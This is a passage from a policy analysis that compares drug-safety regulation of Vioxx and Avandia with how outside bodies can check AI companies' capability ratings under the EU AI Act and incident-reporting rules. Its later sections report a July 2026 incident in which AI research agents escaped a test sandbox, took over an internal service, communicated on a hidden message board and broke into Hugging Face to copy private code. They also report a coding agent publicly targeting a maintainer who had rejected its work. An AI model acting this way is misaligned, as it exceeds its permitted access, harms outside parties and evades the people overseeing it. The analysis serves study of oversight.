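The FDA had also helped pay for a study of medical records. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, Graham and his colleagues examined the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, including 26,748 who had taken rofecoxib. Patients on high doses of rofecoxib had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so other differences between the patients could have affected the result.

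In August 2004, Graham concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that the office that had approved rofecoxib reacted angrily, and that his own managers threatened to stop him from presenting the work at a conference unless he changed his conclusions. A manager called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. Kweder replied that FDA scientists had raised questions about the study's design and did not think the evidence justified such a broad recommendation. She said Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily. Graham did present the study that August, so Senator Charles Grassley's word "silenced" was too strong, even if Graham's account of the pressure is accurate.

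The dispute continued after the withdrawal. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cites a *Washington Post* report that FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit Graham.

Graham's broader complaint was that the officials who approved a drug also judged later evidence against it, while the Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them. He also objected to demanding 95% certainty that an approved drug is harmful. Requiring that much certainty that a drug works before approving it protects patients from useless medicines, but applying the same standard to harm can keep a harmful drug on the market. This is a good argument for acting on weaker evidence when the harm is severe and patients have alternatives. It does not justify withdrawing a drug over every suspected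 risk, since patients can also suffer from losing a useful drug.

Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that the two offices worked closely together and that disagreement was a normal part of science. But she did not object to an independent safety office and thought the idea was worth examining.

Kweder and Gilmartin also disputed Graham's estimate that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Kweder called such figures the product of a mathematical model, and Gilmartin called them speculation. The estimate drew partly on VIGOR, so it may be too high if naproxen protected the heart. Graham's more cautious estimate, from the Kaiser study, was nearly 28,000.

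Grassley also asked Gilmartin about an unpublished, Merck-sponsored study of patient records that by November 2003 had reportedly found a 35% higher risk of acute heart problems. Gilmartin said he did not know the results and that researchers had only recently submitted the study for publication. His answer fits poorly with his claim that Merck promptly disclosed what it learned.

### The 2005 advisory vote and the 2007 Act

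In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee concluded that COX-2 drugs as a class increased the risk of heart attack or stroke. It still recommended allowing rofecoxib to return to the market and Bextra, a similar drug, to stay on it. Citing press reports, Senator Edward Kennedy told the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that ten of the advisory committee's 32 members had ties to the drug industry and that their votes had been decisive.

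The experts' ties to drug companies do not prove that anyone voted for financial reasons. Experts who treat severe pain may work with these companies and also sincerely want another drug available. But when the votes of experts with such ties change the result, the public cannot tell which motive mattered. The recommendation did not bind the FDA, and rofecoxib never returned to the market.

At the same hearing, Kweder said stronger powers to require label changes would be "very helpful". *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change*, in Psychiatric News, reports that another FDA official contradicted her before the committee two days later. The FDA had already asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to study the drug safety system. The institute's 2006 report recommended stronger powers for the FDA and more authority for its safety staff. In 2007, Congress passed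 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which let the agency order label changes and require companies to run safety trials after approval. But the Act left the office that approves drugs in charge of decisions about them after approval.

The FDA could review rofecoxib's safety again whenever it chose, and did so after VIGOR. But Merck largely controlled what evidence could be obtained, because it ran the trials and the FDA could not order new ones. The FDA could determine that a risk existed, but it needed Merck's agreement to add that finding to the label. It could also have begun the formal process of withdrawing the drug, but it never did, and Merck eventually withdrew it voluntarily.

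According to Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified at the 2004 hearing, VIGOR's safety board learned of the heart findings in December 1999. If that was the first sign, the first interval, from first sign to recognition, was short, because Merck received the results three months later and, by Gilmartin's account, was concerned. The second interval, from recognition to determination, lasted four and a half years, until the APPROVe data arrived on 24 September 2004, although doctors got a partial answer from the label after 25 months. The third interval, from determination to action, lasted six days.

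## Rosiglitazone (Avandia), 2007 to 2013

In May 2007, two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic reported that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone appeared to increase the risk of heart attacks. They used trial results that its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had put online because of a legal settlement over a different drug. Merck and the FDA had argued over rofecoxib largely between themselves, but in this case outsiders forced the regulators to look again. The FDA eventually restricted rosiglitazone, and three years later decided that most of the restrictions were no longer justified.

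### How the trial results became public

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In the early trials, which were small and short, patients on the drug had heart problems caused by poor blood flow at 1.8 times the rate of other patients (Nissen, 2013, *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris*). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.6, so chance could explain the difference. The EMA rejected the drug in October 1999, then accepted it in July 2000 for patients whose first treatment had failed or was unsuitable. It also required GSK to run RECORD, a long trial of heart safety.

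The World Health Organization noticed reports of heart problems with rosiglitazone in 2004 and alerted GSK (Cohen, 2010, *Rosiglitazone: what went wrong?*). GSK then pooled its own trials. In September 2005 it found a 29% increase in heart problems caused by poor blood flow, but the increase was not statistically significant. An updated analysis in May 2006 found a 31% increase. GSK gave these findings to the FDA and EMA in 2006. Europe soon added a caution to the drug's label, while critics accused the FDA of withholding the information. Jerry Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, told Cohen that the data stayed hidden because regulators accepted that trial results belonged to the company, even when they concerned the safety of a drug already on sale.

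The settlement concerned the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil). New York State had sued GSK for failing to disclose a possible risk of suicide among teenagers. In 2004 GSK agreed to publish summaries of its clinical trials online, including those of rosiglitazone, which was not part of the case.

### The analysis of 42 trials

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined these summaries with FDA documents and published papers. Of the 116 trials they examined, 48 had lasted more than 24 weeks and had a suitable comparison group. Six of the 48 recorded no heart attacks or deaths from heart and circulatory disease, which left 42. GSK had never published 26 of the 42 in a journal.

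| | Rosiglitazone (15,560 patients) | Comparison (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

The odds of a heart attack are the number of patients who had one divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 1.43 means that these odds were 43% higher with rosiglitazone. Because heart attacks were rare in the trials, the risk was higher by almost the same proportion. If six in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, a 43% increase would add two or three more. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, here from a 3% increase to a near doubling. The interval for deaths extends slightly below 1, so the data were also compatible with no increase in deaths.

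Nissen and Wolski reached this result by comparing the two groups within each trial before combining the trials. Adding up the raw totals would have distorted the comparison, because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In ADOPT, which ran longer than most, 1,456 people took rosiglitazone and 2,895 took other drugs, so the comparison group gained many patients who had more time to have a heart attack. The raw totals therefore seem to contradict the result, since 0.55% of patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 0.59% of the others.

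Nissen and Wolski acknowledged their study's weaknesses. The trials were not designed to measure heart risk, and in most of them no independent panel checked the reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had no records of individual patients, so they could not tell when a heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died. There were only 158 heart attacks in total, so reclassifying a few could have changed the result.

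Rare events also make the result depend on the statistical method. If all the heart attacks in a trial fall in one group, the ordinary odds ratio is zero or infinite, and analysts have to choose how to handle this. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of rosiglitazone's drug class, the increase in heart attacks in the 2007 analysis was no longer statistically significant when other researchers used different corrections. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had them in only one group. In two thirds of the 54 trials, a larger share of comparison patients dropped out, which could have hidden some of their heart attacks and made rosiglitazone look worse.

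The FDA and GSK obtained similar results from their own pooled analyses. But they used largely the same trials, so their agreement showed mainly that Nissen and Wolski had calculated correctly. It could not correct flaws in the trials. Nissen and Wolski's analysis was good grounds for a warning and a better trial, but it didn't prove that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks.

### What GSK did before publication

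On 3 May, more than two weeks before the paper became public, an academic reviewing it for the *New England Journal of Medicine* broke the journal's rules by faxing GSK a copy. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) describes this using company e-mails that the US Senate Finance Committee had released. GSK's statisticians found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". Its research director wrote that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had reached "comparable conclusions", with estimates of the increased risk ranging from 30% to 43%.

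GSK then looked at RECORD's interim results and arranged to publish them. Nissen argues that this damaged the trial's credibility, and that GSK examined the data two weeks before the academics overseeing the trial agreed to this. GSK said it had acted urgently to learn more about the possible risk to patients. Nissen was a party to the dispute, but the most damaging evidence in his account comes from GSK's own staff, whose writing shows that the company privately accepted the calculation, though not that it believed the drug caused heart attacks.

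The early RECORD results could not settle the question. *Rosiglitazone: can meta-analysis accurately estimate excess cardiovascular risk* reports that adding them to the 42 trials lowered the odds ratio for heart attacks only to 1.35, which was still statistically significant. The ratio for cardiovascular deaths, however, fell from 1.64 to 1.08.

### The boxed warning of November 2007

In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. The committee also voted to keep the drug on the market. FDA staff disagreed about what to do, as Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012) describe in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*. The Office of New Drugs wanted a stronger label and a new trial. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, where David Graham had studied rofecoxib when the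 office had a different name, wanted the drug withdrawn. It accepted that the evidence was not definitive, but argued that the danger was serious enough to outweigh the doubt.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, kept rosiglitazone on sale. In November the FDA added the risk of heart attacks to the drug's boxed warning while calling the evidence "inconclusive". It also required GSK to run a trial, later called TIDE, comparing rosiglitazone directly with its closest rival, pioglitazone (Actos). Rosiglitazone had been earning GSK about $3 billion a year. Cohen reports that sales halved once the possible risk became widely known.

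EMA decided in October 2007 that rosiglitazone's benefits still outweighed its risks, but like the FDA, it added warnings. The FDA had allowed the drug to be combined with insulin and now advised against it, whereas EMA had forbidden the combination and now lifted the ban. Pouwels and van Grootheest found this remarkable because the evidence against the combination had grown.

### Europe and the United States divide in September 2010

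On 28 June 2010, Nissen and Wolski published an updated analysis, and Graham and his colleagues published a study comparing older Americans taking rosiglitazone with others taking pioglitazone. EMA opened a review on 9 July at the European Commission's request, and the FDA's advisers met a few days later.

Twelve of the FDA's advisers voted to withdraw the drug, and ten voted to restrict access and strengthen the warnings. Seven wanted only stronger warnings, and three wanted no change to the label. So 20 of the 32 favoured keeping the drug on sale, but 22 favoured at least restricting it. Woodcock again had opposing recommendations from the two FDA offices, and "split the difference", in the words of the Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010).

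Both agencies announced their decisions on 23 September. EMA recommended suspending the drug throughout the European Union. The FDA allowed new patients to start it only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided, with their doctor, not to take pioglitazone for medical reasons. Existing patients could continue if they seemed to be benefiting and acknowledged the risks. Woodcock wrote in a memorandum that the evidence of heart risk was "not robust or consistent", but that no reliable evidence refuted it, according to *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* in Cardiovascular Business.

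One explanation for the different decisions is that Europe had fewer measures left to try. It had restricted rosiglitazone from the start, as a regulator told the Associated Press (*US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill*, 2010), but doctors did not always follow the restrictions. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) study of British records estimated that about 8% of patients on the drug had a heart condition that should have ruled it out. The EMA (2010) could not identify any further measure that would reduce the risk. The FDA had stronger powers, because a law that Congress passed in 2007 after the rofecoxib affair let it make doctors document that each patient was eligible. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner, said the agencies had reached similar conclusions about safety and acted differently because their legal powers differed.

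Pouwels and van Grootheest doubted that this was the whole explanation. The FDA's decision implied that some patients would benefit from rosiglitazone on balance, whereas EMA could not identify any such group. Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010), in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*, defended the FDA's position by citing patients who could not take pioglitazone and a possible link between pioglitazone and bladder cancer. Because there were only two drugs in the class and doubts about both, they saw value in keeping a choice. EMA gave that choice less weight. The difference in legal powers matters, but the agencies also disagreed about how much a small, uncertain benefit was worth.

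According to Pouwels and van Grootheest, the evidence was not much more certain in 2010 than in 2007, and neither FDA office had changed its mind. EMA had favoured renewing the drug's authorisation as recently as March 2010. Pouwels and van Grootheest suggest that regulators acted partly because they no longer had a reason to wait. In 2007 the agencies could postpone a harder decision until the RECORD trial finished. By 2010 it had finished without settling the matter, and the FDA had put the TIDE trial on hold.

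### RECORD and the re-judging of its results

The RECORD trial randomly assigned 4,447 patients who were already taking one older diabetes drug to add either rosiglitazone or a second older drug. After an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group had been hospitalized for cardiovascular disease or had died of it. The hazard ratio, which compares the event rates in the two groups, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. For heart attacks alone, it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both no increase and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found, so RECORD did not rule out their finding.

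Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug. Outside experts judged only the suspected heart problems that the trial's staff sent them, and a doctor who believed in rosiglitazone might have been slower to refer a patient's chest pain. Nissen added that patients in RECORD had heart attacks at less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of pioglitazone, which suggested to him that RECORD had missed most of them. GSK acknowledged that 40% of patients had stopped taking rosiglitazone by the end, which would tend to hide any harm.

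In 2009, EMA accepted the trial's main result based on summaries. The FDA could go further because it requires companies to hand over records of individual patients. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, read the records of 549 patients, which often ran to hundreds of pages. He found 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered those that didn't by four to one. For eight patients, all on rosiglitazone, staff had failed to refer a possible heart problem to the judges. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have produced a statistically significant increase of 40%.

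Marciniak's findings were a good reason to distrust the result, but they didn't show that those 15 heart attacks had happened. Only 100 of the 549 records were a random sample. He chose the rest because the judges had disagreed about them, so they probably contained more errors than the trial's records as a whole. GSK said that an FDA inspection had found no pervasive problems that would make the data unreliable.

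In September 2010 the FDA ordered GSK to commission an independent, patient-by-patient review of the trial's outcomes. The Duke Clinical Research Institute found no significant difference between the groups in heart attacks, strokes or deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes, according to The Medical Letter's *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Unbound*. This answered the charge that biased judging had produced the reassuring result. The review could not fix the problem that many patients had stopped taking the drug, or find heart attacks that had left no trace in the records.

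### Lifting the restrictions

An FDA advisory panel reviewed the new results in June 2013 and voted to loosen the restrictions. The FDA agreed on 25 November. Woodcock, who had imposed the restrictions, said that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Patients no longer had to join a register, and ordinary pharmacies could sell the drug again. The FDA admitted that some uncertainty remained. It ended the last special requirements in December 2015, after finding no relevant new safety information (FDA, 2015).

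The FDA lifted the restrictions too late to make much commercial difference. *AJMC*, a health care journal, reported in *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot* that GSK had not said whether it would market the drug in the United States again. Doctors had switched to other treatments, and a regulator cannot order them to switch back.

The FDA could later reverse the restrictions because, on the day it imposed them, it also acted on their main weakness, the quality of the evidence. It ordered specific work that could raise or lower its concern, and it had the legal power to make GSK pay someone else to do it. Europe's condition for lifting its suspension was harder to meet. GSK had to produce convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, and a general finding of no significant difference would not identify such a group.

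A precautionary decision can also prevent the research needed to correct it. The FDA cancelled TIDE in 2010, against its advisers' recommendation, partly because volunteers would have had to take a drug that the agency had just called suspect. That was a reasonable ethical judgement, but it meant losing a direct comparison of the two drugs. RECORD could be re-judged only because its records still existed. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 likewise ruled out new tests of what the model could do.

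A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the trial was too small, so before a rating is lowered, it is better to fix in advance how large a danger the evidence must rule out. The FDA set such limits for new diabetes drugs in 2008. Its guidance required the upper end of the confidence interval for major cardiovascular events to be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 afterwards. RECORD's main result, with an upper limit of 1.16, would meet the stricter standard, but its original result for heart attacks alone, with an upper limit of 1.63, would not. Although the guidance doesn't apply to heart attacks alone, the comparison shows why Nissen could object to the reversal without disputing the re-judging.

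Later research has not fully cleared rosiglitazone. *Cardiovascular risk associated with the use of glitazones, metformin and sufonylureas* pooled studies of patients in ordinary care and found that the risk of heart attack was about 10% higher with rosiglitazone than with pioglitazone. It urged caution because the studies varied greatly in design and results.

### Financial ties and opinions about the drug

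Doctors and regulators trying to interpret this evidence had plenty of expert commentary, much of it by people with ties to drug companies. Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, collected 202 articles that cited the 2007 analysis or the early RECORD results and commented on heart attacks. Two reviewers, who did not know about the authors' finances, classified each article by its position on the drug. The researchers also searched other publications and the internet for ties that authors had not declared. They based the main results on 180 individual authors to avoid counting prolific writers repeatedly.

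| Author's view of heart attack risk | Authors | Ties to any drug company | Ties to GSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone does not increase it | 31 | 29 (94%) | 27 (87%) |
| Rosiglitazone increases it | 65 | 18 (28%) | 13 (20%) |

The other 84 authors were neutral. Authors who defended the drug's safety were 4.3 times as likely to have ties to GSK as those who thought it dangerous (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.0). The pattern was similar in opinion pieces alone. Of the 90 articles by authors with financial ties, 21 did not disclose those ties, and three of those 21 stated that there were none.

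As with the advisers who voted on rofecoxib in 2005, financial ties alone do not show that money changed anyone's mind, and Wang and colleagues could not measure how much money was involved. Most authors with ties to the makers of pioglitazone also had ties to GSK. Yet authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers wrote 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended it instead of rosiglitazone. Nissen's research centre had received money from both makers, Takeda and Eli Lilly, though he gave his own consulting fees to charity.

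Whether industry ties shaped experts' views or the views attracted the ties matters less to a regulator than the practical problem of choosing advisers. Almost all the experts who defended rosiglitazone's safety had ties to the industry, and such ties were much less common among those who saw a danger. Excluding everyone with a conflict would therefore also have shifted the balance of opinion toward the drug's critics.

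### The four powers and the three intervals

The regulators had the formal power to reopen the decision, but Nissen and Wolski made it hard for them to refuse. GSK held most of the evidence. New York's settlement gave outsiders access to the summaries, and the FDA could demand the patient records, which Marciniak used to challenge RECORD. The FDA and the European authorities made the determinations and imposed the consequences, and could do so over GSK's objections. Within the FDA, Woodcock settled the disagreement between the office that had approved the drug and the office that wanted it withdrawn.

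Recognition came in 2006, when regulators received GSK's analysis, about two years after the World Health Organization's 2004 alert. The public found out a year later. The boxed warning came roughly a year and a half after recognition, and the decisions of September 2010 came more than four years after it. The warning took effect quickly once decided, but the American restrictions took longer. The FDA set out their details in May 2011, and they took full effect that November, 14 months after the decision, as Drug Store News reports. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions 38 months after announcing them.

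## Triggers outside the company: European law and current proposals

Some outside checks on AI companies only let an outsider ask the company to reconsider a rating, while others let an outside body make the decision. Similarly, Nissen and Wolski reopened the question of rosiglitazone's safety, but only regulators could settle it. Most AI laws and proposals only let outsiders ask for a review. The European Union's AI Act goes further, since the European Commission can test a model and require its developer to restrict it, although it can't change the developer's own rating.

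### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

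The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. This standard, which is close to the one for a drug safety signal, requires neither actual harm nor proof that the developer broke a rule.

Raising an alert is harder than opening a file at the FDA, which one employee can do. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel. An alert does not settle the matter by itself. After informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. Article 90 sets no deadline for this and does not require the Commission to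 explain a decision not to act.

The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The announcement, dated 3 August, mentions no alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the public might not know if the panel has issued one since.

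Other outsiders can contact the AI Office without a vote. The office runs a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about that model's developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. But these channels are for reporting breaches of the Act, and a developer can underestimate a model's capabilities without obviously breaching the Act.

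### Designating a model as a systemic risk

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must normally notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or after it learns that the model will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert.

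Here an outside body decides, even if the company objects. But the class to which it assigns models has no tiers. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly belong to that class already because of the computing power used to train them, so designation could not move one of them from High to Critical.

Article 52 sets out an explicit reassessment procedure only for developers who want a designation lifted. They must wait at least six months after the decision to apply, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". The article gives outsiders no right to request a stricter assessment of a model already in the class. The six-month wait keeps companies from contesting decisions repeatedly, but it is long by industry standards. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after it published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol.

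### The Commission's powers to test and restrict models

Since 2 August 2025, developers of AI models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

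The Commission can start by requesting documents from a developer, including technical files and model reports. A developer that fails to respond or gives misleading answers risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, so it does not have to wait for one.

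*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It is dated 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission may demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. METR had no comparable access or powers after the intrusion.

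The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude those who have. This check is sensible, though many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers. The Commission will therefore have to weigh independence against expertise when it chooses experts.

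If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the European Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk under *Article 93*. The Commission may also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article describes these measures as requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined, so they carry more legal weight than the FDA's request that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys.

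In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary grounds for thinking that the developer has infringed the Act. After an unexpected incident, the Commission could not use this power if the developer had followed every rule but underestimated its model. The US health secretary, by contrast, can suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard without accusing the manufacturer of wrongdoing.

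None of these provisions lets the Commission change the tier a company has assigned to its model. Often it wouldn't need to, since it can demand safeguards or remove a model from the European market whatever its tier. But a tier also determines what happens inside the company. OpenAI's Critical rating is supposed to halt development, and removing a model from the market does not do that. The Commission might instead treat a badly wrong rating as a breach of the law, because developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It would then have to show that the assessment was inadequate, which is harder than showing that it turned out to be mistaken.

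Under the July regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This rule applies to proceedings that could lead to a fine, not to capability ratings, but the companies' frameworks have no equally direct rule for reopening decisions.

### Incident reports and Model Reports

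The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

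| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

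The AI Office learns of an incident from an incident report, but the report doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the model's rating. The closest requirement in the code is its rule on Model Reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must submit one before release and update it "as risks evolve". OpenAI's promise to reassess a model when an incident has materially undermined the case for accepting its risks comes from this part of the code. The developer still judges whether an incident meets that standard, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask for the reasoning, test the model and disagree.

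New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents but does not give officials the power to change a model's tier. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, list the Act among the laws that used companies' own frameworks as a foundation.

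### The eight-criterion escalation framework

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether reporting rules cover the incidents that matter by writing their own rules and applying them to ten cases. Their eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response form a flowchart with three possible results: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard.

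The first two criteria are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is out of scope, as military uses may be. Under the third, an incident is escalated at once if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if somebody has stolen its weights, or if the developer has lost control of it. Under the fourth, assessors group incidents that share a root cause. The fifth is the type and severity of harm, the sixth is whether several countries are needed to contain the incident, and the seventh is whether irreversible damage in one country affects others. The eighth covers near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere.

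Five of the ten cases led to escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to an alert and three to no action. Comparing their criteria with existing law, Gomez and colleagues found that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, so some of the most dangerous incidents go unreported until it is too late. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon but be unable to see what that person does next. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time the harm is visible.

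One alternative comes from public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die. Acting before the harm is known makes even more sense for capability ratings, because the harm a model causes is a poor guide to its abilities.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise rules that consider each incident in isolation. European financial firms have to count computer failures that share a cause together, so several minor failures can count as a major one. A similar rule for AI could help with ratings, because ten escapes from a test by the same method are better evidence of what a model can do than a single escape, which might be a fluke.

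The evidence for the criteria is thin. The team that wrote them also chose the cases and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the five escalations, over deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, are hard to reconcile with the severity scale. The team escalated both for severe harm after grouping many small harms, but reports that neither reached the "severe" level in any single category.

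A more practical objection is that automatic triggers could produce too many alarms. If each of the 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted had led to an international response, governments would soon have stopped paying attention. This is less of a problem if the trigger only requires a company to review its own rating, which takes far less effort than mobilising several governments.

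### Applying the rules to the July 2026 intrusion

The table applies the eight criteria to the Hugging Face intrusion. Each date is the earliest on which someone at OpenAI had the information needed to apply that criterion, whether or not they recognised its importance.

| Criterion | What would have met it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Responders traced the alert to agents taking a test | 27 June |
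| 2. Scope | No exclusion applied | 27 June |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Agents had found a route out of their sandbox; later, responders found that they had taken over an internal service | 27 June, or 5 July on a stricter reading |
| 4. Pattern | Agents were again using the message board that staff had noticed in May | 27 June |
| 5. Harm and its severity | Agents had broken into Hugging Face and copied private code, but the harm was probably not "severe" | 20 July for harm; severity not met |
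| 6. Cross-border spread | The two companies contained the intrusion without needing several governments | Probably not met |
| 7. Irreversible cross-border harm | None known | Not met |
| 8. Near miss | The agents had exploited a flaw in software that other organisations also used | 6 July |

The third criterion decides the result, because loss of control leads to escalation whatever the harm. It would have applied 14 days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, or six days before on the stricter reading. The stricter reading has some support in the original test cases. In one, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and Gomez and colleagues gave the case only an alert.

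An earlier trigger might not have led to earlier action. On 27 June the on-call staff had the relevant facts and advised that the test could continue. To escalate, they would have had to know the criterion and accept that it applied. Escalation would also have brought in governments rather than the people at OpenAI who rate models. The framework would need an added step to trigger a reassessment.

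The European rules would have applied later:

| Rule | Earliest date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the breach of OpenAI's own service | 10 July | Whether that breach was serious enough, and whether the Act covered the models |
| Qualified alert | 21 July | A majority of the panel, which was only just starting work |
| Report on the Hugging Face breach | 25 July | Whether the Act covered the models |
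| Evaluation or restriction by the Commission | 2 August | The Commission's decision to act |
| Updated Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol | No fixed date | OpenAI's view of whether its case for accepting the risk still held |

The two reporting dates are deadlines, each five days after OpenAI discovered a breach or its models' part in it. The later deadline fell four days after OpenAI had told the public, so a report then would have added detail but no warning. A report filed on the earlier deadline, 10 July, would have reached the AI Office the day before the agents began running commands at Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, but preparing the report might have made OpenAI's leaders ask what the agents had been doing.

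The Act probably did not cover the research model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. The code's opening recitals extend developers' duties to the period before release, but that fits a model intended for release better than one that will never be released. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI had built the research model from the same base as a product it sold. It could also rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played the smaller part in the incident.

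There is also some doubt about whether the intrusion counted as a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues note that all four categories in the Act's definition require harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The code lists cyberattacks separately, so a cautious signatory would report one even if nobody was hurt.

### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

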